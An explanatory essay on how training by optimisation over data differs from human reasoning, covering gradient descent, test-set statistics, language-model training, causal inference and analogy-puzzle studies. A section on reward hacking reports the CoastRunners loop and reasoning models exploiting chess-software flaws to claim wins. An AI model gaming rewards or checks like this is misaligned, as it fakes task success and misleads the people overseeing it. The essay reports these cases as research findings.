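# How optimisation over large data sets differs from human reasoning, and whether data can cover every scenario

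## What does it mean for an AI system to optimise over data?

Developers build most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems with machine learning. They collect many examples of a task and have a computer adjust a mathematical formula until its outputs fit those examples well, instead of writing out the rules themselves. Systems that translate text, recognise faces and answer questions in conversation are built this way. Some outperform the best human experts at their task, but the same systems can fail on cases that a person would find easy, often because the examples included nothing similar. Researchers, engineers and regulators therefore ask how this adjustment differs from human reasoning, and whether any collection of examples, however large, can include every situation that a system will meet in use.

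A *model* is a formula that takes an input, such as a photograph or the first half of a sentence, and computes an output, such as a name or the next word. The model contains adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, and changing them changes the output for the same input. *Optimisation* means adjusting the parameters step by step to improve the model's score on a stated *objective*, a formula that turns the model's errors into one number. When a lower score is better, engineers also call the objective a *loss*. During training, the computer calculates the objective on a set of examples called the *training data*.

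Training data are a sample from a *distribution*, which is the statistical term for the kinds of cases that arise and how often each arises. A hospital that trains a model on last year's chest X-rays wants it to work on next week's. The hospital's distribution might contain many healthy lungs, a fair number of pneumonias and, very occasionally, a rare tumour. A nearby children's clinic has a different distribution.

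### Gradient descent on two data points

A simple example is the model y = wx, which multiplies the input x by its only parameter, w. The training data are two input-output pairs, (1, 2) and (2, 4). In both, the correct output is twice the input, so a person sees at once that w should be 2.

The computer reaches the answer differently. It needs an objective, which here is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the predictions and the right outputs. For these two pairs, the error simplifies to 2.5(w − 2)². The standard way to reduce such an error is *gradient descent*. The computer calculates the slope of the error, or gradient, at the current value of w. This is the rate at which the error would rise if w went up slightly. The computer then moves w in the opposite direction, by the slope multiplied by the step size, a small number that the engineer chooses.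 In this example the slope is 5(w − 2). If w starts at 0, the slope is −10, so a step size of 0.1 raises w by 1.

| Steps taken | w | Predictions for x = 1 and x = 2 | Mean squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2.5 | −5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 and 3 | 0.625 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 and 3.5 | 0.156 | −1.25 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to 2 and so cuts the error to a quarter. The value never quite reaches 2, so the engineer stops when the error is small enough. The procedure uses only the slope at the current value of w, and never the idea of doubling. With a step size of 0.2, a single step would land exactly on 2, while with 0.5, w would jump from 0 to 5 and then to −2.5, and the error would grow each time.

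With billions of parameters the procedure is the same, except that the computer calculates a slope for every parameter at once. Using all the data at each step would take too long, so engineers use a small random batch of examples instead, a method called stochastic gradient descent. The error also no longer forms one smooth valley. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a surface with many local minima (valleys that are not the deepest one) and even more saddle points, where the slope is zero but the error could still fall in some direction. The randomness of the batches can move the parameters out of a poor valley. In practice they don't need to reach the deepest valley, because approximate solutions work well enough to be useful.

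### The best answer depends on the objective

Suppose a commuter's last five journeys to work took 30, 30, 30, 30 and 80 minutes, and a model must forecast the next one with a single number. Under squared error, the best number is the mean, 40, which gives an average squared error of 400, compared with 500 for a forecast of 30. Under absolute error, which counts the size of each miss without squaring it, the best number is the median, 30. The average miss is then 10 minutes, compared with 16 for a forecast of 40.

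Squaring the errors makes a miss of 50 minutes count 25 times as much as a miss of 10, so the one bad day raises the forecast considerably. With absolute error, moving the forecast by a minute changes each journey's error by a minute, however far off the forecast is. Raising the forecast above 30 would therefore increase the error on four journeys and reduce it on only one, so the forecast stays at 30.

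This matters wherever a distribution has a long tail on one side. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) discusses the problem for forecasts of violence, which have such a tail. A forecaster who expects to be scored by squared error should report her mean. If the organisers then apply absolute error, for which she should have reported her median, they penalise her for an honest forecast. The choice of score often follows custom. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), squared error is the most popular score in academic work, while businesses widely use the absolute percentage error, presumably because sales and costs cannot fall below zero.

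A commuter with a train to catch would have missed it on one day in five if she had allowed either 30 or 40 minutes. She needs an objective that penalises arriving late more than arriving early. If the penalty for lateness is large enough, the best forecast on these data rises to 80 minutes. A record of a million journeys would give more precise estimates of the mean and the median, but she could not work out from it which objective to use.

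### Error on the sample and error on the distribution

In the calculations so far, the error was an average over the training data. Call it the *sample error*. For n examples it is

sample error = (1/n) × the sum of the losses on the n examples.

A developer wants a low *expected error*, which is the average loss over all the cases the distribution would produce, weighted by how often each arises. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that nobody can calculate it, because nobody knows the distribution. Training therefore reduces the sample error instead and relies on the two being close. Statisticians call this *empirical risk minimisation*, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats the training of neural networks on labelled examples as one instance of it.

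If someone wrote down a model in advance, the law of large numbers says that its average score approaches its expected score as the number of independent cases grows. But the computer chose a trained model from a vast range of candidates because it scored well on this sample. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of university class notes, explains that the standard guarantee applies to any one given candidate, while a learner needs it to hold for all candidates simultaneously.

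A model that stored every training example and looked up the answers would have a sample error of zero, but it would have no stored answer for a new photograph and could only guess. It would have failed at *generalisation*, which means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. Milder versions of this fault, which engineers call overfitting, are common.

Learning theorists have tried to guarantee in advance that a model will generalise by limiting how flexible a family of models may be. These guarantees are rigorous but of little practical help for large neural networks. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* estimates that they might require trillions of examples or more on tasks where networks generalise from thousands. These networks are flexible enough to fit random labels, yet they usually do well on real problems. So a low training error is not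 enough to tell whether a model generalises.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) splits the gap between a trained model and the best possible one into three parts. *Approximation error* arises because the form of the model cannot express the true relationship; if y really grew as the square of x, no value of w in y = wx would be right. *Estimation error* comes from training on a sample instead of the distribution. *Optimisation error* comes from stopping before the minimum, as at w = 1.5 in the table. The paper treats all three as zero or positive, but optimisation error can be negative. The parameters with the lowest sample error need not have the lowest expected error, so stopping short of the sample minimum may produce a model that does better on new cases, and engineers often stop early for this reason. The total still cannot be negative, and the paper's broader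 claim that real training never reduces it to zero seems right.

### The held-out test

Theory gives little assurance beforehand, so developers test the model after training. Before training, they set aside part of the data, the *test set*, and they measure the finished model on it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which the field depends. The trick works only if the training and test data stay separate. *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a teaching page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, requires that the test data stay out of the whole procedure, including the choice of settings such as the step size. Developers who need to compare settings usually set aside another portion of the data, the validation set.

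A test result says something about future cases only under an assumption about where the cases come from. The usual one is that training and later cases are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning separate draws from one unchanging distribution. Given that, the mathematician Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 puts a number on how far a test can mislead. For a model tested on n fresh cases, each of which it gets either right or wrong,

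probability that test error and true error differ by t or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin at 95% confidence. With n = 10,000 the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points, so a model that gets 5% of the test cases wrong has a true error rate between roughly 3.6% and 6.4%. The formula does not include the number of parameters or the size of the population. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400. Dive into Deep Learning gives roughly 15,000 because it bounds the gap between the measured and true error rates in one direction only, and 10,000 when it uses an approximation that holds for large samples.

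The margin of 1.4 points applies only to the distribution that produced the test cases. If the hospital tests the model on its own X-rays and then sells it to the children's clinic, Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee about the model's performance there. The margin also stops applying if the hospital's own patients or machines change, which is called a *distribution shift*. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* says that once the distributions may differ, nothing follows about performance on new cases without a further assumption about how the distributions differ.

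*Mathematical theory of deep learning* also notes in a footnote that real samples typically aren't independent. If the 10,000 X-rays came from 200 patients, with 50 nearly identical images each, the test would contain something closer to 200 independent cases, which would give a margin of almost ten points.

The formula also assumes that the developer chose the model without looking at the test set, so reusing a test set can make its scores less reliable. If she tests 20 models, each with an independent 5% chance of a misleading score, there is a 64% chance that at least one score will mislead. Widening the margin to 1.8 points corrects for this if she chose all 20 models before seeing any results, but not if each new model depends on the scores of earlier ones. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives an example in which k programs answer yes or no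 at random, and those that happen to beat 50% on the test set are kept and vote on each answer. On the test set, the vote beats chance by a margin that grows in proportion to √(k/n), but on new cases it is no better than chance. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that such worst cases may be too pessimistic a guide to ordinary practice. Even so, a public test set that thousands of teams have used for years no longer meets the formula's conditions.

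### How developers train large language models

The systems behind current chat products use the same method at a very different scale. They are built on neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, describes as layers of interconnected nodes. Each connection has a strength, or *weight*, and the weights are the parameters. In a network for images, the early layers may come to respond to edges and the later ones to faces. The network develops these features during training because they lower the loss, without engineers writing them in.

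Training starts with *pretraining*. For a language model, the objective is to predict the next word from the words before it (strictly, the next token, a word or a fragment of one). The model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that follows in the text. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one in two, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it, which is a large part of why the method scales. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

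Predicting text is a different objective from stating the truth. Suppose that in the training text "the capital of Australia is" comes before "Canberra" eight times in ten and before "Sydney" twice. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50. One that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has an average loss of 0.93, although it is nearer the truth. The model that reproduces the frequencies in the text, including the mistakes, has the lowest loss. In real training, the surrounding words often show whether a passage comes from an atlas or a careless forum post, and a large model can use them, but the objective is still to predict what people wrote.

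Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text but is not yet much of an assistant. In *post-training*, developers may first train it further on chosen examples of good answers. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the *reward*, and training changes the weights to make high-reward answers more probable.

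A model with one parameter and two possible answers illustrates the mechanism. Answer A earns a reward of 1 and answer B earns 0, and the model initially gives each with probability 0.5. The average reward equals the probability of A, and at each step the computer increases it by adjusting the parameter in proportion to the slope of the average reward. If a logistic curve turns the parameter into a probability and the step size is 1, the first two steps raise the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.56 and then to 0.62. The computer uses only the rewards to do this, without an example answer to copy.

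The source of the reward varies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements and score answers in bulk. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes these programs as checkers of outcomes. A correct final answer can therefore receive the full reward even when the reasoning behind it is nonsense.

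In reinforcement learning, the training examples are the model's own outputs rather than a fixed sample, so the data change whenever the weights do. A Go program, for example, can generate its training games by playing against itself. It is also hard to identify a single objective for a finished chat system. Maier and colleagues point out that developers train in several stages, each with its own objective, and usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model produced by the previous stage. They describe the result as a blend of partly conflicting objectives.

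### Training compared with search at the time of use

Everything described so far changes the weights. Using the finished system is called *inference*, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged. In the small example, training sets w to 2, and inference then takes x = 3 and returns 6.

A system can also search during inference. To find which input gives an output of 10, a program might try x = 4 and get 8, try x = 6 and get 12, and then settle on x = 5, while the weight w stays at 2. The program is adjusting a candidate answer to one question, whereas training adjusts the parameters used for every question. The search doesn't change the weights unless developers later use its results as training data.

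Large language models do something comparable when they write out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle about a thing that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without such steps answered "sugar cube". A reasoning system tried a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against the clues and answered with the coffee bean. Other systems generate many complete answers and use a checker to choose among them. According to the same report, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, and less from simply making models larger.

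The two processes are connected. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve the chains of thought, so the weights shape how a model searches. Maier and colleagues also cite research in which trained networks appear to run something like an optimisation procedure internally while they process a prompt. The quality of a search depends on what assesses the candidate answers. If an exact checker assesses them, as with mathematical proofs in a formal language, a long search can find correct answers that the model would rarely produce on the first attempt. Without one, the model must assess its answers with the same weights that produced them, so a mistake that training left in those weights can survive any amount of search.

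### When a high score is not what the designers wanted

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course and collect points on the way. Researchers trained a program to maximise the points. As Maier and colleagues retell the case, the program learned to loop endlessly, picking up checkpoint rewards, and did not finish the race. The optimisation succeeded, but the designers had wanted a program that wins races. They had used points as a stand-in, or *proxy*, because in ordinary play, players who collect points also progress through the race. The program found a way to collect points without progressing.

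More training data would, if anything, have made the problem worse, because further practice on the same objective would have made the system better at the loop. A larger sample tends to close the gap between sample error and expected error, but not the gap between an objective and its purpose. A held-out test that counts points does not reveal this second gap either.

Failures of this kind are called *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such anecdotes, reports that experienced developers have come to expect loopholes in most reward functions, and it does not blame the person who designed the reward. It recommends distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing. Sometimes the objective interacts badly with a quirk of the simulated environment, and sometimes with the way the system receives its observations or with the actions available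 to it. The collection also stresses that the problem arises in any system that maximises an objective, with or without reinforcement learning.

Newer cases come from language models. When researchers told reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to win against a chess engine, the models often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win once the opponent looked too strong to beat by legal moves. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisited a set of small simulated tasks in which the system sees one reward and the experimenters also score it on a hidden safety objective. Frontier models, with no training on those tasks, regularly earned a high visible reward but did poorly on the hidden objective. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. Reinforcement learning did not correct these failures. Because the problem appeared before any training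 on the tasks, a badly chosen target can cause harm when a model pursues it during use, as well as when training on it changes the model's weights.

Writing a better objective is difficult, partly because a developer has to reduce many human wishes to a simple score, which loses information. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls this objective compression. Maier and colleagues go further and regard some mismatch as inevitable, since people's preferences are vague, vary with context and leave many odd cases undecided. A reward model trained on human judgements does not avoid the problem, because it is itself a trained model with estimation errors.

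A mismatch between the measure and the goal does more harm the harder the computer optimises. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Suppose an answer's rating is its true quality plus an error, quality varies by a few points, and one answer in a thousand gets an undeserved bonus of 50. Picking the higher-rated of two answers will usually work well, but the highest-rated of a million will almost certainly be one of the thousand or so with the bonus, and its quality is likely to be ordinary.

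Maier and colleagues draw on recent mathematical work that makes this precise in terms of how often extreme values occur. When extremes of true quality are more common than extremes of the error, stronger optimisation keeps helping. As extremes of the error become relatively more common, optimisation first becomes useless and can then become harmful, meaning that results on the true goal get worse as the score improves. They think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on how far developers optimise. This default is a conjecture, because the proofs cover only particular families of distributions, and the paper itself says that nobody can determine in advance which case applies, since nobody can write the true goal down as a formula. Even if the conjecture is wrong, a developer will see the score rise in all of these cases, so she has to judge a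 sample of the outputs by some other means to find out which case she is in.

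## How does human reasoning differ from optimisation over data?

Developers make a model by training it, and any reasoning the model does comes afterwards, in use. Many comparisons between people and AI overlook this and compare a machine's training with a person's deliberation. The two look nothing alike, but a person's deliberation doesn't look like the evolution and upbringing that produced the person either, and natural selection involves no thought.

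Knowing what a system was optimised for also doesn't settle how it works. Natural selection favoured people who left surviving descendants, yet people use contraception, and a mathematician working on a proof isn't trying to have children. Likewise, developers train language models to predict the next word, but a model could do this in different ways. A model that correctly continues "347 × 29 =" may have memorised the answer or may have multiplied the numbers, and the training objective rewards both equally. Researchers can tell which it did only by testing the finished model or studying its internal workings.

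The analogy between training and evolution is loose. The human genome holds roughly 750 megabytes of information, far too little to list the hundred trillion or so connections in a brain, so genes mostly specify how a brain grows and learns. Training sets every weight in a language model directly. GPT-3, the OpenAI model tested in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), has 175 billion weights, or about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. People also keep learning as they think. Someone who solves a puzzle today will probably remember the trick tomorrow, while a language model starts afresh unless its developers retrain it or the software around it saves notes.

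### Learning from a few examples

People can often learn a new concept from a single example. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum tested this in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In one test, participants saw one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 drawings by somebody else. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, a standard neural network for images 13.5%, and a network designed to compare pairs of images 8%.

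The researchers' own program had the lowest error rate, 3.3%. It treats a character as a series of pen strokes and searches for the strokes most likely to have produced the drawing. When it drew new examples of a character, judges could tell its drawings from people's only 52% of the time. The program had learned from 30 other alphabets how people tend to draw, and its search for the most likely strokes is itself an optimisation. The participants also had far more than one example to go on, because they had spent years reading and writing. So the experiment doesn't separate human learning from optimisation over data, but it does show how much a learner gains from suitable building blocks, which here were strokes.

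Large language models have since acquired a version of this ability. A user can put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model will often continue the pattern without any change to its weights. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested open models on letter puzzles, such as changing "a b c" to "a b d". After two examples, the models could largely apply the rule that moves the last letter one place forward in the alphabet. They did much worse when the rule moved the first letter one place back. On that rule, a Gemma model from Google got the changed letter right in 23.6% of cases after two examples, although it copied the unchanged last letter correctly every time.

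A model that learns from two examples in a prompt has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, put the training data of the latest language models of early 2024 at about 13 trillion tokens. A child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years. The model therefore gets some 350,000 times as much, and a child would need 1.8 million years to hear it all. The gap has grown since GPT-3, whose training text came to just over 400 billion tokens, about 11,000 times the child's total.

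The ratio depends on what one counts. A token can be a fragment of a word, and a five-year-old has not learned contract law, programming or dozens of languages. Children also see, touch and ask questions. By one common estimate, an eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or roughly 100 terabytes over five years of waking life. Thirteen trillion tokens of text take up about 50 terabytes, so the child may receive more raw data. But children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so visual data can't be what makes up for the shortage of words, and people do seem to learn language from far less data than models do.

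### Prediction and intervention

A model can predict outcomes correctly and still be a poor basis for deciding what to do. In the invented hospital records below, doctors give a drug mostly to severe cases.

| | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 recover | 8 of 20 recover |
| Mild cases | 19 of 20 recover | 72 of 80 recover |
| All cases | 59 of 100 recover | 80 of 100 recover |

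A model given only whether patients were treated should predict a 59% recovery rate for treated patients and 80% for untreated ones. Those predictions would be accurate for future patients at the same hospital. But a doctor who withheld the drug based on them would do harm, because the drug helps both severe and mild cases. If all 200 patients took it, 72.5% would recover, and if none did, 65% would. Calculating those figures requires knowing that severity affects who gets the drug, a fact the table doesn't contain. The doctors could supply it, or researchers could make it irrelevant by assigning the drug at random.

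The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question: what goes with what (association), what happens if somebody acts (intervention), and what would have happened otherwise (counterfactuals). *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* (Grimaldi, 2026) explains that answers at one level don't determine answers at the next. Even if a perfect trial found recovery rates of 72.5% with the drug and 65% without it, we still wouldn't know how many patients the drug helped or harmed. It might rescue 7.5% of patients and harm nobody, or rescue 35% and harm 27.5%.

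Grimaldi concludes that text-only language models remain limited on questions about interventions and individual counterfactuals. This limitation plausibly results from learning from a fixed record, but it doesn't apply to machines in general. Text also contains reports of experiments and statements about causes. A reinforcement learning program acts and observes the result, which is a form of intervention. People, for their part, often infer causes from correlations alone.

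In direct comparisons, the gaps between people and models are modest. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* tested whether models could match objects that belong together, such as a ruler and a compass, and choose an unfamiliar object that could serve as a tool to solve a problem. GPT-4 scored 83.3% on matching and 75.9% on tools, where people did better. Each score has a standard error of more than four points, so GPT-4's drop between the tasks could be chance. The drop for GPT-3.5, an older model, from 73.1% to 58.9%, is less likely to be chance. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) used a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came close to human performance, although it made more failed attempts than people did. OpenAI's o1 did better than DeepSeek-R1.

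### The case for theory-driven reasoning

Felin and Holweg, who work on strategy and management, base a general account of human thought on the ability to intervene. In their view, AI systems keep belief in proportion to existing data, while people can hold a belief that the evidence seems to refute. A person can then work out what would make the belief come true and run experiments that produce the missing evidence. Felin and Holweg call the mismatch between belief and evidence "data-belief asymmetry" and regard it as the source of new knowledge. A theory also directs attention, since people need some idea of how something works to tell which facts count as evidence.

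Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird above 50 pounds could fly and concluded that people never would. The physicist Lord Kelvin said he did not have "the slightest molecule of faith in aerial navigation". The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896, and the American scientist Samuel Langley failed in front of large crowds nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. Felin and Holweg argue that nobody who updated their beliefs rationally on this evidence would have expected the Wrights to succeed.

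The Wrights instead asked why the earlier machines had failed, and they broke flight down into lift, propulsion and steering. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel, varied the shapes and angles of wings and recorded the results. They found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. They also studied birds, looking at how a bird positions its wings in a turn rather than how much it weighs.

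Felin and Holweg add a thought experiment about a language model trained on everything written up to 1633. If someone asked it about Galileo's claim that the earth goes round the sun, its answer would follow the majority of its texts and describe him as deluded. The model could not distinguish his unpopular claim from the astrology of his fellow astronomer Tycho Brahe, because it can only count how often people have asserted something and can't run an experiment.

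But most educated people in 1633 would have given the same answer. Galileo and the Wrights are poor examples of how people reason in general. Kelvin and LeConte also reasoned from theories about what makes flight possible, but the Wrights had a better theory and better measurements. The earlier evidence was also less one-sided than Felin and Holweg suggest. Lilienthal made many successful glides before his death, and in 1896 an unpiloted steam-powered model built by Langley flew about a kilometre. Someone who weighed all the evidence could reasonably have thought that a piloted machine was close.

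The thought experiment also conflates how a model is trained with how it is used. Without access to the world, a model trained on the data available in 1633 could not test Galileo's claim, and nor could a scholar locked in a library. If the model could request observations and receive the results, it would no longer have that limitation, and we cannot tell from its training objective alone what it would do with the results.

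### Airbnb and the problem of choosing a success afterwards

*Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, a 2025 opinion column in Communications of the ACM, applies the argument to business and calls this kind of reasoning "counter-to-data". According to the column, AI goes from data to prediction to decision, whereas people can begin by disagreeing with the data, then form a hypothesis and run experiments that produce data. The column's example is Airbnb, whose founders wanted travellers to stay in strangers' homes. Investors and lodging experts dismissed the idea, and the column claims that no evidence suggested it was plausible. The founders reasoned that it would work if they could match hosts with guests and get strangers to trust each other, for example through ratings, and they experimented until it worked.

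The founders had precedents for both parts of their plan, so the claim that there was no evidence is wrong. Owners had been renting out holiday homes through the website VRBO since 1995, and eBay had shown that ratings could persuade strangers to trade with each other. The founders lacked proof that the combination would work.

A larger problem is that Felin and Holweg picked both cases knowing they had succeeded, and they admit that they "opportunistically selected" them. If 1,000 inventors each defied the evidence and had a 1% chance of being right by luck, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. If insight raised each inventor's chance to 5%, the probability would be even closer to 100%. A historian would find a success to write about either way, so finding one is almost no evidence for insight over luck. Flight and Airbnb do refute the claim that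 going against expert opinion is always a mistake, but they can't show how often people are right to do so, or that a machine couldn't have done the same.

To support the general claim, researchers would have to record contrarian beliefs before outcomes are known, count the failures, and give an AI system the same information and chance to experiment. Felin and Holweg cite field tests of their theory among entrepreneurs, but these tests compare founders with other founders, not with machines.

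The column also cites two findings that are more systematic. In a study of startup competitions, disagreement among the judges was the best predictor of a startup's eventual success. Another study found that venture capitalists who rely on data-driven tools tend to favour startups that resemble past ones, and such startups are less likely to become major successes. The second finding supports the column's warning, at least for the tools those investors used. The first is mixed evidence, because a model could use the spread of the judges' scores as an input. Disagreement also means that some of the judges were wrong, so the finding doesn't show that any particular judge could pick the winners.

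### Choosing goals and settling for good enough

Developers choose the objective that training minimises. Felin and Holweg consider formulating a problem a higher form of intelligence than solving one, and they think people have this ability and AI does not. People do seem freer to choose their goals, since the Wright brothers could have kept selling bicycles instead of pursuing flight. But the brothers did not choose the curiosity or ambition that moved them, and a model given a broad request also has to set intermediate goals. People and models differ more clearly in who sets the final goal and who can abandon it.

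Even with a fixed goal, people rarely look for the best possible option. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people lack the information and computing power to find it. Instead, they set a level that would satisfy them and take the first option that reaches it. If the search takes too long, they lower the level. Simon later called this *satisficing*.

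A tenant, for example, scores flats from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and each viewing takes effort worth 2 points. If she views 20 flats and takes the best, she can expect a score of 95, or 55 after subtracting 40 points for effort. If she takes the first flat that scores at least 80, she will need five viewings on average and can expect a score of 90, or 80 after subtracting 10 points for effort.

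No cut-off does better than 80. If her best flat so far scores 80, the next viewing has a one in five chance of beating it, by 10 points on average. The expected gain is therefore 2 points, the same as the points she loses by making the viewing. She should keep looking if her best flat scores below 80 and stop if it scores above. Once the points lost by searching are counted, satisficing with the right cut-off is the optimal policy.

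Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths generalised this idea in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), which treats human thought as the best use of limited time and memory. A researcher first states the problem a mental process has to solve, then lists the procedures a brain could plausibly run and the time and memory each needs. She works out which procedure gives the best result after taking those demands into account, compares it with what people do, and revises her assumptions if the two differ. On this view, reasoning is optimisation, and many apparent errors result from saving time and memory.

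In anchoring, people who estimate a quantity start from a number at hand and don't move far enough from it. One possible explanation is that each further adjustment improves the estimate less, so at some point adjusting is no longer worth the time. If so, people should adjust less when time matters more, and adjust more when errors matter more. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues confirmed both predictions in experiments in 2018.

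One objection is that almost any behaviour is optimal for some choice of costs. Predictions made in advance, as with anchoring, partly answer this. Simon's objection is harder to answer. The tenant could calculate the cut-off of 80 only because the example gave her the distribution of flats, which real tenants don't know. Working out how much to think also takes thought. It is safer to say that people often behave roughly as an optimiser with their limits would, which doesn't show that their brains carry out the optimisation. Machine training isn't pure optimisation either, since engineers routinely stop it before it reaches a minimum.

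Human judgement also varies in ways that economising doesn't easily explain. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% when pricing the same case. The median difference was 55%. The book uses mean squared error, which equals the square of the average error, or bias, plus the square of the noise, to show why this matters. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, because the company loses business on policies it overprices and money on those it underprices. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein infer that mechanical rules, which give the same answer every time, have an advantage over people in predictive judgement.

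The column replies that idiosyncrasy is useful, and both sides have a point. Noise is purely harmful when each case has one right price, but it can help when many people search for something new and only the successes matter. If startups each have an independent 10% chance of success, ten investors who all back the same one have a 10% chance of backing a success. If each investor backs a different one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Language models' answers also contain noise. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* tested seven models ten times on each of 12 reasoning tasks because their answers varied between attempts.

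### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

One careful test of whether models reason or merely recall uses letter puzzles. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what should "i j k l" become? Most people answer "i j k m". In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle, and the researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3.

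Critics suspected that GPT-3's training data had included similar puzzles, so they used what *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls counterfactual tasks, which keep the reasoning the same but change a familiar convention. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) used a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) used altered alphabets more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They made 28 alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place, plus others made of symbols, and tested 263 people and three GPT models. If "b" and "u" trade places, for example, the letter after "t" is "b", so "q r s t" should become "q r s b".

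On the simplest problems, across all alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well whatever the alphabet, while the models did markedly worse on the altered alphabets. The difference between people and models shrank on harder problems, where people did badly too. On the hardest, people scored 26% and GPT-4 20%.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that language models struggle with shuffled-alphabet puzzles because finding a letter's place requires counting along a list, which they do badly. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the shuffled puzzles. Writing out intermediate steps in words improved its accuracy, but not enough to match people. When GPT-4 could also write and run code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that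 of the human participants. Nobody told it to use the code for counting, but in one example it converted "q a h v" and "q a h m" into positions in the alphabet, identified that the last letter had moved two places, and applied the same step to a new string.

Some of this evidence is thin. Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of the same title reports only 120 problems for the version with code. On one type of problem, that version got nine out of ten wrong because it did not use the code to check the interval. But the preprint also reports similar results with an alphabet the researchers had made up, so memory of published puzzles is unlikely to explain the results.

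Lewis and Mitchell answered that the puzzles don't require counting, only seeing which letter comes next in the list. Their own checks support this, since GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, even in shuffled alphabets. The column in Communications of the ACM gives naming the next letter as an example of what language models struggle with, although it cites Lewis and Mitchell's work. Lewis and Mitchell also found a similar weakness in puzzles without an alphabet. In grids of digits with one entry missing, GPT-4 scored 81% and people scored 72% when the gap was in the usual bottom-right corner. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 48%, while people scored 77%.

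Webb and colleagues have shown that a system built around GPT-4 can solve analogies unlike anything in its training data, which refutes the strong claim that it only retrieves from that data. This does not establish that the model is robust. GPT-4 lost much of its accuracy after a small change that people hardly noticed, such as moving a gap, and difficulty with counting does not obviously explain the drop.

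Researchers have only partly retested newer models. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave adults, children aged seven to nine and four language models simple puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols.

| Correct answers | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
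| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
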